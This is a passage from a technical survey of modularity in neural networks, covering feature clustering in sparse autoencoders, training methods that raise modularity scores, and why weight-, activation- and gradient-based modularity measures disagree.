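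Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report a higher rate of reappearance in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 SAEs with 16,384 features each on GPT-2, and a feature reappeared in another SAE about 75 percent of the time on average. They counted a feature as reappearing if its decoder direction was similar, whereas Paulo and Belrose also required similar encoder directions, so the percentages are not directly comparable. Most features reappeared either in nearly every SAE or in almost none. The unstable ones had little effect on GPT-2's predictions, but together they covered much the same region of activation space in every SAE. A lobe is also a large region, so it could be more stable than the features in it. Repeating the clustering on SAEs trained with different seeds would test this.

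The groups found also depend on how similarity between features is measured. In a small study of feature clusters, *From Token Lists to Graph Motifs* (2026) found a cluster dominated by alphabetic patterns when it compared the tokens that occurred near each feature's activations, but not when it compared decoder directions. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) divided features by direction into two groups, containing about 25 and 75 percent of the features. The smaller group fired on a narrower range of tokens than the larger one, but the two did not differ in subject matter.

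### Groups tested by intervention

Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, build on the lobes study and also test what their groups do. They link features in neighbouring layers of Gemma 2 2B when the features' activations have a correlation above 0.9 across the tokens of a short prompt. They then drop features that fire on more than 1 percent of tokens in general text, and treat each connected set of the remaining features as a group.

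For a question about China's capital, this produced one group of features for China and another for capital cities. Switching off the China group and amplifying the Nigeria group changed the answer from Beijing to Abuja. The table gives the percentage of attempts in which the model gave the intended new answer after the researchers changed the concept (such as the country), the relation (such as "capital of") or both.

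| Task | Features changed | Concept | Relation | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country facts | Groups | 96 | 93 | 90 |
| Country facts | Single most influential feature | 83 | 83 | 75 |
| Word translation | Groups | 75 | 98 | 64 |
| Verb transformation | Groups | 48 | 23 | 19 |

The ability to recombine concepts and relations is evidence of reuse, because the same "capital of" group works for different countries. The country groups were also specific, since switching them off left accuracy at 100 percent on other country facts and on verbs, and at 93 percent on translation. Switching off the verb groups reduced accuracy on country facts to 73 percent, so those groups were not specific.

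These results warrant caution because Deng and colleagues chose some groups by hand after seeing the effects of removing them, and the tasks cover only 10 countries, 11 words and 8 verbs. Comparing groups with single features also doesn't isolate the value of the grouping, because a group contains more features. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) uses a better control for its own groups by intervening on influential features with the same total influence, regardless of which group they belong to.

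High correlations are also easy to get in short prompts. If two features fire only on the word "China", their correlation is close to 1 whether or not one affects the other. Some groups may therefore consist of all the features that respond to one word, which would fit the finding that 8 of the 10 country groups begin in the first layer.

*ADAG* (2026) avoids this by grouping units by their causes and effects instead of by shared firing. It estimates how much each input token contributes to a unit's activation and how much the unit contributes to each possible output. It then compares units on each measure and takes the harmonic mean of the two similarities, so that units need to match on both. Units with similar inputs often push the output in opposite directions. Similarities of 0.9 for inputs and 0.1 for outputs combine to 0.18, and a negative similarity counts as zero. *Circuit-Diff*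 (2026) notes that the method has been demonstrated on neurons but could also be applied to SAE features. A researcher still has to choose the number of groups.

Selecting features by how often they fire can give quite different results from selecting them by their effect on the model's answers. In *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (2026), the features most frequently active during spatial reasoning overlapped partly across languages, but those with the most influence on the model's answers overlapped much less.

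Grouping features by effect is also difficult because the same feature can have different effects in different contexts. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, removed single features after layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, the same place as in the lobes study, and recorded how the scores for possible next tokens changed. Few features changed the scores in a consistent direction. Features associated with copying or applying a rule were especially variable, probably because the right output depends on what the model has to copy in each prompt. A few of them were active in several such tasks, which suggests that the model reuses them. But a method that compares effects on particular output words could put two copying features in different groups, even if both do the same job.

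## Training methods that increase modularity scores

Researchers have also tried to make networks modular by adding terms to the loss, injecting noise or choosing special starting weights. Most of these methods raise the score they target and slightly reduce accuracy. A higher score can mean that computation is divided among the network's parts, or that the network performs the same computation with different weights.

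### Eigenvalue penalties and clustered starting weights

Filan and colleagues tried penalizing eigenvalues of the normalized Laplacian, the matrix used in spectral clustering. A graph is easy to divide into k clusters if the kth smallest eigenvalue of this matrix is close to zero, so they added 0.1 times the sum of the second, third and fourth smallest eigenvalues to the loss. In the six-neuron network used earlier, with weights of 4 along each path and 1 between the paths, the second smallest eigenvalue is 0.4. Halving the weights between the paths lowers it to 0.22. They normalized the weights because a ReLU network could otherwise lower its eigenvalues by rescaling its neurons.

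They tested the penalty on small MLPs trained on MNIST digits shrunk to 7 × 7 pixels, with ten networks in each condition. The table gives average n-cuts for twelve clusters.

| Penalty | Pruned | n-cut | n-cut of shuffles | Lower than all shuffles | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 10.02 | 10.04 | 2 of 10 | 95.7% |
| Yes | No | 8.93 | 8.14 | 1 of 10 | 95.9% |
| No | Yes | 7.11 | 7.43 | 4 of 10 | 93.4% |
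| Yes | Yes | 5.51 | 6.31 | 7 of 10 | 89.6% |

Without pruning, the penalty lowered the n-cut without reducing accuracy, but shuffling the weights lowered it further. The reduction from the penalty therefore came from the sizes of the weights and not from their arrangement. With pruning, the arrangement did matter, since most networks had lower n-cuts than all their shuffled versions. The penalty also raised the pruned networks' error rate from 6.6 to 10.4 percent, though Filan and colleagues write that little accuracy is lost.

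Another method, which takes less compute, changes the initial weights and leaves the loss unchanged. It randomly assigns each hidden neuron one of c tags before training. It then multiplies the weights between neurons with different tags by β and the weights between neurons with the same tag by 1 + (1 − β)(c − 1), which keeps the average absolute weight the same. With c = 10 and β = 0.6, the factors are 0.6 and 4.6, so about 46 percent of the weight between hidden layers initially joins neurons with the same tag, instead of 10 percent. MLPs initialized this way became more clusterable in both absolute and relative terms, especially after pruning, and lost no test accuracy.

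The method was much less effective in convolutional networks. The researchers used β = 0.8 for these, which puts only 28 percent of the weight between neurons with the same tag. This weaker initial clustering may explain part of the difference. Because the tags are random, the final clusters may be remnants of the starting weights and need not match any division in the task. Filan and colleagues did not test what the clusters from either method do.

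### Neurons with positions in space

Brain-inspired modular training gives each neuron a position in space and penalizes long connections. It also occasionally swaps neurons' positions to find a better arrangement. In *Growing Brains*, Liu, Khona and colleagues applied this method to recurrent networks trained on tasks with common subtasks. Ordinary training can produce groups of neurons with similar functions in such networks, but the neurons in a group are not close together or strongly connected. With this method, neurons with similar functions became neighbours and formed strong connections. The method also balanced performance and sparsity better than L1 regularization or no regularization.

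Penalizing long connections should make wiring more local. The finding that neurons within local groups also shared functions is more informative, because the penalty does not reward this. But functional groups can form without this method, so the result shows that wiring and function became better aligned, not that the neurons became more specialized.

Constraining the signs of a network's weights can also raise its modularity score. In *Leveraging Dale's Principle as an Inductive Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) require all of a unit's outgoing weights to have the same sign, which is learned during training. On Yang and colleagues' 20 tasks, their network matched an ordinary one in accuracy and scored higher on a measure of modularity that takes signs into account. In a simpler decision task, units that responded most strongly to the same signal excited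 one another and inhibited units that responded most strongly to the other signal. As in Yang and colleagues' networks, a score based on the absolute values of the weights could miss these groups.

### The clusterability loss

Swapping neurons requires a separate search, which is too expensive to run at every training step. Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, instead target the score they used to measure ordinary models, the share of squared weight inside clusters, because gradient descent can raise it directly:

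C = Σ (Wᵢⱼ² for i and j in the same cluster) / Σ Wᵢⱼ².

Ordinary models score close to the chance level, which is 1/k for k clusters. To raise the score, the paper's method divides each layer into four equal blocks of neighbouring neurons before training. It then trains on the loss L = L_task − λ Σ C, where Σ C is the sum of the chosen layers' scores. The paper gives λ as 40 in one place and 20 in another. Starting instead from clusters found by an algorithm brought no lasting benefit.

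Fine-tuning the language model Pythia-70m with this loss for two passes through its training text raised C from 0.240 to 0.966 with four clusters and from 0.120 to 0.946 with eight. Because C uses squared weights, small weights barely affect it, which can make the clusters look more separate than they are. If all weights inside clusters had one size and all weights between clusters had another, a C of 0.966 with four clusters would still leave about a quarter of the total absolute weight between clusters.

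Golechha and colleagues also measured the size of the circuit that a network uses for each class. They repeatedly removed connections that did not contribute to recognising the class, then counted the remaining parameters. On CIFAR-10, the circuits in an ordinary network averaged 61 percent more parameters than those in a clustered one. The team found a similar difference on MNIST but did not try larger models because the procedure is slow.

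This reduction is much larger than the number of weights that the loss discourages. The loss discourages weights between clusters, and a 64 × 64 layer with four clusters has 3,072 of them, only 1.1 percent of the network's 271,424 parameters. The paper gives the number as 1,024, but that is the number of weights inside clusters. The effect probably spreads to the previous layer, where each neuron has 4,096 incoming weights. If a class uses only one cluster of 16 neurons, its circuit no longer needs the weights that feed the other 48.

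The researchers tested for specialization by running networks with only one cluster active and with only that cluster switched off. In the clustered CIFAR-10 network, one cluster was sufficient and necessary for recognizing trucks. But arbitrary blocks of neurons in the ordinary network also specialized in particular classes. In a version of the language model Gemma trained on chemistry questions, clusters hardly specialized in either the modular or the ordinary model, and the modular model performed worse. Golechha and colleagues conclude that the loss did not increase task specialization, though they note that their tests may have used the wrong level of detail.

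Their results for GPT-2 are hard to use because the main text and an appendix interpret the same chart in opposite ways. According to the main text, most examples in the modular model had only one or two clusters that could solve them alone, while many examples in the ordinary model had three or four. According to the appendix, examples in the modular model often had three such clusters out of four, and examples with none were more common in the ordinary model.

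### Higher scores for the same computation

C can rise without any change in what a network computes. Suppose a ReLU neuron has an incoming weight of 4 from its own cluster and 1 from the other cluster, while a second neuron has an incoming weight of 1 from each cluster. The layer's C is 17/19 = 0.89. Multiplying the first neuron's bias and incoming weights by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 leaves the network's outputs unchanged, but raises C to 1,601/1,702 = 0.94. Reordering the neurons can also raise C, because the blocks are fixed in advance.

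Golechha and colleagues' experiment on modular addition may be a larger example. They trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. It solved the task completely even though every component was almost perfectly clusterable. Ordinary transformers solve this task by representing numbers as sine and cosine waves. The modular one had very similar wave patterns in its embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent its inputs. The researchers take this as a sign that both learned the same algorithm, but the embeddings are only one part of the network, so the later steps could still differ.

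A modular network could be easier to analyse than a non-modular one even if both use the same algorithm. Golechha and colleagues argue that modular networks have less room for superposition, because the number of nearly orthogonal directions grows exponentially with the number of neurons. If each feature stays inside one block, four blocks of 16 neurons can represent far fewer features than one block of 64. Golechha and colleagues have not yet tested whether sparse autoencoders work better on modular models.

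### Noise that grows with activity

The methods above reward a particular pattern of wiring. *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (Qian, Liang and Fiete, 2025) instead added noise to each neuron's activation during training. The network had three hidden layers of 32 neurons and had to compute four separate functions, each with its own input and output. An ideal modular solution has four parallel pathways, but a network can also mix the inputs in its early layers and separate them later.

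The noise added to a neuron with activation h has a variance proportional to |h|^α. With α = 0, all neurons receive equally strong noise. With α = 1, the variance grows in proportion to activity, as it does in some biological neurons, and with α = 2 it grows with the square of activity. Networks trained without noise or with α = 0 did not develop modules. Networks trained with α = 1 or 2 developed four groups of neurons, one for each function.

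The noise in neuron i reaches neuron j multiplied by the weight Wⱼᵢ, so the expected squared error it causes there is proportional to Wⱼᵢ²|hᵢ|^α. With α = 2, adding this up over all connections gives a penalty that needs no noise:

L_WA = Σ Wⱼᵢ² hᵢ².

For each neuron, the penalty multiplies the squared norm of its outgoing weights by its squared activation. With α = 0, the activations have no effect and only L2 regularization remains.

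The penalty can favour separate pathways when L2 does not. Suppose a layer has to pass on two signals, a and b, which are each 0 or 1 with equal probability. It can use one neuron for each signal, or it can use the combinations (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2 and recover the signals in the next layer. Both designs have the same sum of squared weights, so L2 does not distinguish them. In a linear network, L_WA also averages 1 for both. But a ReLU neuron cannot output a negative value, so the second combination needs a bias of 1/√2 to stay at or above zero. The bias increases the neuron's activity, which raises the average L_WA of the mixed design to 1.5, while separate neurons still average 1.

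The experiments are consistent with this account. L_WA produced modules in nonlinear networks without noise, while L2 did not. In a linear network, even noise with α = 2 did not produce modules. Modules were weaker with tanh and sigmoid activations, which level off at high inputs. A penalty on activity alone also produced modules but left some neurons permanently inactive. L_WA avoids this because it barely penalizes activity in neurons with tiny outgoing weights. Dropout also produced modules. It changes a neuron's output by either 0 or −h, so the variance of the change grows with h², as in the α = 2 case. This might help explain why dropout made Filan and colleagues' MLPs more clusterable.

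Qian and colleagues also changed the task to test whether the modules follow its structure. When the network had to combine two inputs before applying the functions, the first layer had three groups, one of which received both inputs, and the later layers had four. When it had to combine two results at the end, it mixed them only in the last layer. The penalty therefore changed how the network organized the computation. Each pathway also handled a different function, so structural modularity and specialization rose together.

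This task especially suits modules because each function has its own input and output. The four functions are different, so there is no opportunity for reuse. Stronger noise made the modules clearer but increased the test error. The amount of data needed for modules to appear grew exponentially with the number of inputs, because the network has to learn from examples which inputs do not affect which outputs.

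### Sparse weights and functional tokens

L1 regularization can encourage specialization even though it contains no term for modules. *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks* tests this in an MLP with three hidden layers of 300 neurons. The network receives two binary numbers, a and b, and computes a + b, ab, a², b² and a(a + b) at the same time. The loss includes the sum of each layer's average absolute weight, multiplied by l.

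After training, the researchers set one weight at a time to zero and measured how much the result for each rule changed. For each rule, they kept the quarter of the weights in each layer that mattered most, leaving out those with practically no effect, and called the resulting subnetwork a functional token. They then scored each selected weight by how its importance is divided among the rules. A weight scores 1 if it matters for only one rule, 0.375 if it matters equally for two, and 0 if it matters equally for all five. The overall score, M, is the average of these scores, with more important weights counting for more.

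The median M in the three layers of weights leading to the hidden neurons was 0.278, 0.375 and 0.277 without regularization. With a regularization strength of l = 5, it rose to 0.883 in the deepest of these layers, but the first layer remained only weakly specialized. Doubling l to 10 brought no further gain (0.874). L2 regularization at l = 5 produced larger subnetworks and lower scores in the deeper layers.

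The tokens were also specialized in function. At l = 5, a token for one rule performed that rule almost as well as the full network, using far less than a quarter of the weights, and did worse on the other rules. Without regularization, the tokens were larger and preserved their rules less well. These accuracies are relative to the full network trained with the same penalty, so they don't show whether the penalty made that network less accurate.

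The separate outputs may account for much of the specialization. If the penalty leaves a neuron in the last hidden layer connected to the outputs for only one rule, every weight into that neuron affects only that rule and scores 1. Csordás and colleagues found a similar separation when two additions had their own outputs, even though both needed the same operation. A high M therefore shows that different weights affect different outputs, but some of those weights could be duplicating the same calculation.

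The researchers also recombined tokens to compute a(a + b) without retraining. In one arrangement, the addition token computed a + b and the multiplication token multiplied the result by a. In the other, separate tokens computed a² and ab, and the addition token added them. At l = 5 and l = 10, both arrangements were at least as accurate as the full network on this rule.

The regularization penalty made the tokens more compact, but recombination also worked without it. The researchers converted each intermediate result to zeros and ones and fed it back in as an ordinary input. A full network could be used the same way, by reading off its answer for a + b and entering that answer as a new number. The experiment shows that the extracted parts work, but not that the original network reuses its addition to compute a(a + b).

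### Competition between modules

Rossigneux and Haroun (2026), in *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules*, reward differences in when modules are active. They divide a layer into modules, usually four, and convert the strength of each module's activations for an image into a probability. Only the strongest module stays active, and the others are set to zero. The added loss is

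0.1 × (average entropy for each image − entropy of average use).

Entropy is low when one module has most of the probability and high when the probabilities are equal. The first term therefore favours a clear choice for each image, and the second favours equal use of the modules overall. Suppose there are two images and two modules. If a different module has a probability of 0.9 for each image, the expression in brackets is 0.33 − 0.69 = −0.37. If the same module has a probability of 0.9 for both images, it is 0. The added loss does not use the images' classes.

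The researchers compared this method with ordinary training and with Golechha and colleagues' clusterability loss. The table gives accuracy and the mutual information between an image's class and its strongest module. The mutual information is 0 if the two are unrelated and at most 1.39 with four modules.

| Training | Accuracy, ImageNet-100 | Information, ImageNet-100 | Accuracy, CIFAR-100 | Information, CIFAR-100 |
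|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.8% | 0.036 | 47.8% | 0.114 |
| Clusterability loss | 57.7% | 0.049 | 49.0% | 0.139 |
| Sparse competition | 57.8% | 0.649 | 48.9% | 0.493 |

Neither method reduced accuracy much, but only competition made the choice of module strongly related to class. Related classes, such as different kinds of dog, also shared a module about three times as often as expected by chance. However, the added loss directly rewards a link between images and modules, so the high information score doesn't by itself show that the modules do different jobs.

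Rossigneux and Haroun therefore assigned each class to the module that was most often strongest for it, then removed one module at a time. The table shows the average drop in accuracy, in percentage points, for classes assigned to the removed module and for all other classes.

| Training | Layer | Assigned classes | Other classes | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Second | 32.2 | 21.6 | 10.6 |
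| Clusterability loss | Second | 37.4 | 15.5 | 21.9 |
| Sparse competition | Second | 22.4 | 11.4 | 11.0 |
| Ordinary | Third | 19.9 | 13.1 | 6.8 |
| Clusterability loss | Third | 24.5 | 10.6 | 13.9 |
| Sparse competition | Third | 27.3 | 9.2 | 18.2 |

In the second layer, competition raised the information score about eighteenfold but hardly changed the difference in damage. In the third layer, competition made the difference nearly three times that of the ordinary network, which is better evidence of specialization. The clusterability loss also increased the difference in both layers, a more favourable result than Golechha and colleagues found. But it divided the classes unevenly, assigning most of those in the third layer to one or two modules, whereas competition spread them almost equally over all four.

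The competition terms can raise the information score without producing modules that work alone. In a control experiment, Rossigneux and Haroun trained networks with the same terms but kept every module active. Which module was strongest still became related to class, but accuracy fell when only that module ran during testing. The modules had become dependent on one another, and they worked separately only if training had also run them one at a time.

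## Why different measures disagree

Training with Golechha and colleagues' clusterability loss can raise a network's clusterability score without changing what the network computes. Scores based on raw weights share this weakness, and the effect can be large.

### One function with many n-cuts

Suppose a network has two inputs, two ReLU hidden units and two outputs. Each input connects to its own hidden unit, which connects to its own output, forming two chains in which every weight is 1. Each input also connects to the other chain's hidden unit with a weight of 0.5. If the inputs are 2 and 4, the hidden activations are 2 + 0.5 × 4 = 4 and 4 + 0.5 × 2 = 5, and the outputs are also 4 and 5.

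The network's outputs stay the same if we multiply the hidden units' incoming weights and biases by a positive number c and divide their outgoing weights by c. Multiplying a ReLU's input by c multiplies its output by c, so the two changes cancel. With c = 10, the hidden activations become 40 and 50, the outgoing weights become 0.1, and the outputs are still 4 and 5.

The n-cut does change. The total weight between the chains is 0.5c + 0.5c = c. In each chain, the input has degree 1.5c, the hidden unit 1.5c + 1/c and the output 1/c, which gives a volume of 3c + 2/c. The n-cut of the two chains is therefore

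2 × c/(3c + 2/c) = 2c²/(3c² + 2).

This is 0.01 at c = 0.1, 0.40 at c = 1 and 0.66 at c = 10, so the same function can look almost perfectly modular or only weakly modular depending on c.

The task loss doesn't depend on c, but a penalty on the weights does. The sum of squared weights, 2.5c² + 2/c², is lowest at c ≈ 0.95, where the n-cut is 0.38. The sum of absolute weights, 3c + 2/c, is lowest at c ≈ 0.82, where the n-cut is 0.33. L1 and L2 regularization could therefore produce different n-cuts in networks that divide the work identically. Comparing a network with its shuffles doesn't solve the problem, because each hidden unit can have its own factor, which changes how uneven a layer's weights are and so changes the shuffles too.

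Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*, call a network degenerate when many choices of parameters implement the same function. They argue that degeneracy obscures a network's structure in its raw parameters and activations, and that a description that stays the same across these choices should be easier to interpret. They also argue heuristically that modular networks tend to be more degenerate. A theory of learning predicts that training favours degenerate solutions, so this would be a reason to expect some modularity. However, that prediction applies directly only to networks at the lowest possible loss, which real networks rarely reach.

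### Upstream and downstream clusters

Measuring what units do can avoid the rescaling problem, but researchers must choose whether to group units by similar responses to inputs (upstream) or similar effects on outputs (downstream). Suppose hidden units 1 and 2 both copy input a, while units 3 and 4 both copy an independent input b. Units 1 and 3 feed one output, and units 2 and 4 feed the other. The upstream clusters are {1, 2} and {3, 4}, and the downstream clusters are {1, 3} and {2, 4}. Both divisions describe the network correctly, but each has a Q of 0.5 on the measure that produced it and −0.5 on the other.

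Lange and colleagues compared two upstream and two downstream measures. In the table, hᵢ is the activation of unit i, x is the input, y is the network's output and L is the loss. To compute each measure, they averaged the quantity shown in the table across the images, then took the absolute value.

| Measure | Type | Quantity for units i and j |
|---|---|---|
| Covariance | Upstream | Product of the two activations' deviations from their means |
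| Input sensitivity | Upstream | Σₚ (∂hᵢ/∂xₚ)(∂hⱼ/∂xₚ), summed over pixels |
| Output sensitivity | Downstream | Σₖ (∂yₖ/∂hᵢ)(∂yₖ/∂hⱼ), summed over outputs |
| Loss Hessian | Downstream | ∂²L/∂hᵢ∂hⱼ |

The two sensitivity measures use Jacobians, which are tables of first derivatives. Each measure also has a normalized version, Sᵢⱼ/√(SᵢᵢSⱼⱼ), which turns covariance into absolute correlation. Rescaling the units of a ReLU network doesn't change the normalized versions, because the scaling factors cancel. Without normalization, scaling up one unit strengthens its upstream links and weakens its downstream links.

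Lange and colleagues treated the similarities between units in each hidden layer as link weights and searched for the division into clusters with the highest Q. They first split the units using eigenvectors, then tried moving single units between clusters. In the main experiment, they trained 270 MLPs on MNIST, each with two hidden layers of 64 units, and kept the 249 that reached at least 80 percent accuracy. They varied the strength of dropout, L1 or L2 regularization. They also trained wider networks with 256 units per layer and deeper ones with five hidden layers.

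They had predicted that dropout would lower Q, but it raised Q the most, especially on upstream measures. L2, which they had expected to have hardly any effect, raised Q somewhat, and L1, which they had expected to raise it, had a surprisingly weak effect. In the wider networks, dropout's advantage shrank and L1 began to raise Q on downstream measures, though too much L1 soon harmed performance. In the deeper networks, dropout affected upstream measures most in the early layers and downstream measures most in the later ones.

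Dropout also made Filan and colleagues' MLPs more clusterable relative to shuffled versions of the same networks, so its effect appears on both measures. The effects of L1 and L2 are less consistent. But Lange and colleagues think dropout raises Q by making units within a cluster near-copies of one another, which has little to do with modules in the ordinary sense. They infer this because Q rose while the number of clusters hardly changed. This isn't conclusive, because Q would also rise if units in different clusters became less alike. Qian and colleagues found that dropout could separate four independent functions, so it may produce near-copies in some tasks and separate pathways in others.

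The choice of measure also determined which units were grouped together. Upstream measures mostly agreed with one another about the clusters, as did downstream measures, but the two types agreed little with each other. The same pattern appeared in the wider and deeper networks. The downstream measures already largely agreed before training. Training made the upstream measures agree with one another and slightly increased their agreement with the downstream ones.

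That early agreement probably follows from the definitions. With ReLU units and cross-entropy loss, the Hessian is a weighted version of output sensitivity, and the weighting depends on the network's predicted probabilities. In an untrained network, each of the ten digits gets a predicted probability near 0.1, so the weighting is nearly even and the two measures give almost the same result. Agreement between them is therefore weak evidence that the modules are real.

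MNIST may also be a poor test, because it is unclear whether recognising digits has a modular solution. Lange and colleagues suggest that upstream and downstream clusters might match better in larger models trained on more structured tasks.

### What each kind of evidence misses

Measures based only on weights don't account for how neurons activate on real data. A neuron with large weights has no effect if it never fires on real inputs. If two neurons always have the same activation and connect to a third with weights of 4 and −4, their contributions cancel out, but a graph of absolute weights shows both connections as strong.

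Units can have correlated activations because they share a common cause, even if they don't contribute to the same computation. In the example above, units 1 and 2 are perfectly correlated because they copy the same input, but they feed different outputs. Units can also contribute to the same computation without being correlated. Suppose two units carry independent bits, a and b, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. A neuron in the next layer that computes ReLU(a + b − 1) is active only when both bits are 1, so it depends on both units even though their correlation is zero.

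Gradients describe only the effect of a very small change. A tanh unit with a total input of 3 has an activation of 0.995 and a slope of about 0.01, so it appears to have almost no influence on later layers if we measure their gradients with respect to its input. But changing that input to −3 would reverse the sign of its activation. Averaging over many inputs helps only if some of them fall where the slope is larger.

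The loss Hessian has a similar limitation, because images that the network classifies confidently contribute little to it, even though they may be most of the data. If the network gives one digit a probability of 0.99, that digit's main weight in the Hessian is 0.99 × 0.01 ≈ 0.01, compared with 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 when the network gives all ten digits equal probability.

*ADAG* avoids choosing between upstream and downstream similarity by requiring two units to match on both, but this rule would find no groups in the four-unit example. Hod and colleagues' weight-based and activation-based clusters performed about equally well on most tests, but they could still have contained different neurons. Even two rankings based on the same attributions, one using signed values and the other absolute values, selected largely different neurons in Pythia-410M.

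### Rotating the coordinates

All these measures also depend on the coordinates that describe a layer. For example, a linear network with two separate chains and weights of 1 has an n-cut of 0 between the chains. If we rotate the hidden layer's coordinates by 45 degrees and reverse the rotation in the next layer, every weight has an absolute value of 0.71. The outputs are unchanged, but the n-cut of the same two groups is now 1, the value expected for a random division.

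A rotation can also create or remove correlations. Two uncorrelated units with variances of 4 and 1 have a correlation of 0.6 after a 45-degree rotation. Rotating many such pairs separately would turn each pair into a correlated group. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds a rotation that removes every correlation in a layer, and therefore every cluster based on correlation.

ReLU limits this freedom because it acts on each neuron separately, so a rotation would change which values it sets to zero. Other parts of a network have no such constraint. Bushnaq and colleagues point out that the output of an attention head depends only on the product of two of its weight matrices. We can rotate the coordinates between these matrices without changing the product. Clusters of those coordinates would reflect an arbitrary choice of basis (the set of directions used as coordinates), unless the researcher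 had a principled way to select it.

### The local interaction basis

In *The Local Interaction Basis*, Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024) choose the basis using both activations and gradients. For each layer, they use PCA to find uncorrelated directions, drop those that hardly vary, and rescale the rest to equal variance. Any rotation would then leave the directions uncorrelated, so activations alone cannot determine which rotation to use.

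The method uses gradients to determine the final rotation. Working backwards from the output, it calculates how each direction affects each feature in the next layer on every example. It stacks the resulting Jacobians into one matrix and applies SVD, which finds directions and ranks them by their total effect on the next layer. It drops directions with no effect and scales the others by their importance. Apart from the cutoffs, the result does not depend on the layer's original coordinates, so the two-chain network would have the same description at every value of c.

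The links between features come from integrated gradients, which multiply a feature's activation by the average gradient on the path from zero to that activation. For tanh at 3, this gives 0.995, the function's full output, whereas multiplying 3 by the gradient at the end of the path gives only 0.03. In practice, the researchers used the gradient at the end of the path, which is exact for the ReLU layers and which they found to be a good approximation for GELU. They then divided the graph of features with the Leiden algorithm, a successor to Louvain that also maximizes Q.

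Bushnaq and colleagues compared the method with PCA alone in five transformers trained on addition modulo 113. Features in the new basis were no more likely to represent a single wave frequency, but fewer of them were irrelevant to the output. To keep 99.9 percent accuracy, the attention layers needed fewer links in the new basis in all five models, while the feed-forward layer needed fewer in only three. In one model, chosen as the clearest example and analysed with a specially tuned γ, the modules mostly separated the frequencies. The modules in the other models were less clear, and Bushnaq and colleagues concluded that their clustering method was unreliable.

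The basis was more useful in small MLPs trained on CIFAR-10. It always needed fewer links than PCA, and in one network 25 links between each pair of layers preserved accuracy. In each layer, a single direction largely separated animals from vehicles. The final layer's direction ranked a random animal and a random vehicle in the right order 93.2 percent of the time, compared with 94.6 percent for the whole network. Setting this feature to its average value for the correct category raised accuracy from 47.6 to 54.6 percent. Because this gives the network part of the answer, the gain shows that the network uses the feature but doesn't rule out the feature having other roles.

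The method did not find modules in language models. Removing 80 to 95 percent of the links in GPT-2 small caused only a limited increase in loss, but the same was true with PCA. The first four directions mainly encoded a token's position in the text, and most of the others were hard to interpret. Results for TinyStories-1M, a much smaller language model, were similar or somewhat better.

Bushnaq and colleagues suspect the method failed because it assumes a layer has no more features than dimensions. If GPT-2 stores features in superposition, no rotation can give each one its own coordinate. GPT-2 could therefore still have modules despite the negative result. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) avoids choosing a basis for activations by dividing the parameters into simple components. It trains these components and uses as few of them as possible for each input.

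### Communities in the residual stream

Researchers can also compare correlations and gradients in the same model to test whether units that vary together also matter together. Fernando and Guitchounts (2026) did this in *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* for Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Gemma 4 E4B, using 1,000 text passages. They treated each coordinate of the residual stream as a unit, linked it to the 20 units it correlated with most strongly, and kept the signs of the links. This gave 6 to 87 communities per layer.

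They then calculated each layer's Jacobian, which records how a small change in each unit affects every unit after the layer. They divided the Jacobian into blocks, one for each pair of communities, and replaced the entries in each block with their average. If the communities matter to the computation, averaging by community should preserve more of the Jacobian than averaging over random groups of the same sizes.

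The communities passed this test in all 32 layers of OLMo before any training, scoring a median of 19.2 standard deviations above the random groups. This was the largest effect across all models and training stages. The skip connection, which adds a layer's input to its output, may explain much of it. An untrained layer changes the residual stream only slightly, so each unit mainly affects itself and the same communities can persist from one layer to the next. Fernando and Guitchounts recommend that studies of activation graphs include an untrained model as a baseline, because without one, researchers may mistake an effect of the architecture for an effect of learning.

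During training, a unit's position in the graph became related to its influence. The researchers calculated each unit's participation coefficient, 1 − Σ(share of the unit's links in each community)², which is 0 if all its links are in one community and 0.5 if they are split equally between two. Before training, no layer of OLMo showed a significant difference in influence between the 10 percent of units with the highest coefficients and the 10 percent with the lowest. A third of the way through pretraining, the high-coefficient units had more influence on the next layer in 14 of the 32 layers, and by the end they had more in 24.

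The effect was small, though, with a median difference of about a quarter of a standard deviation in the final model. If influence followed a normal distribution, a random unit from the high group would outrank one from the low group only about 57 percent of the time. The sign of the effect also varied. In Gemma, units that bridged communities had more influence in 4 of 42 layers and less in 13. They tended to have more influence in layers that mostly preserved the direction of small changes, and less in layers that changed it.

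The results also depended on the clustering algorithm. The table gives, for each algorithm, the percentage of layers in which bridging units had significantly more influence. The researchers used the last one, a signed version of the Constant Potts Model, for their main results.

| Clustering method | OLMo, untrained | OLMo, a third trained | OLMo, final | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InfoMap | 0 | 9 | 13 | 47 |
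| Leiden, γ = 1 | 0 | 13 | 25 | 3 |
| Leiden, γ = 2 | 0 | 28 | 38 | 9 |
| Constant Potts Model | 0 | 44 | 75 | 50 |

All four methods support the conclusion that training created the effect in OLMo, but they give different estimates of how widespread it is. In Llama, the estimates range from one layer to half of the layers.

The Jacobians also exclude any influence from other tokens through attention, because Fernando and Guitchounts passed one token at a time through each layer. Their units are a choice of coordinates, which they describe as channels of a shared workspace rather than separate computing elements. Rotating the residual stream and adjusting the surrounding weights would change the communities and each unit's influence while leaving the computation nearly the same.

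### Comparing the measures

Information-theoretic definitions of a module, covered in the next section, avoid the rescaling problem because rescaling a neuron does not change the information it carries. The table compares the main measures used so far. "Rescaling" means the change by a factor c in the two-chain example. Reordering the neurons does not affect any of the measures, provided that any groups chosen in advance move with the neurons.

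| Measure | Input | Changes that do not affect it | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
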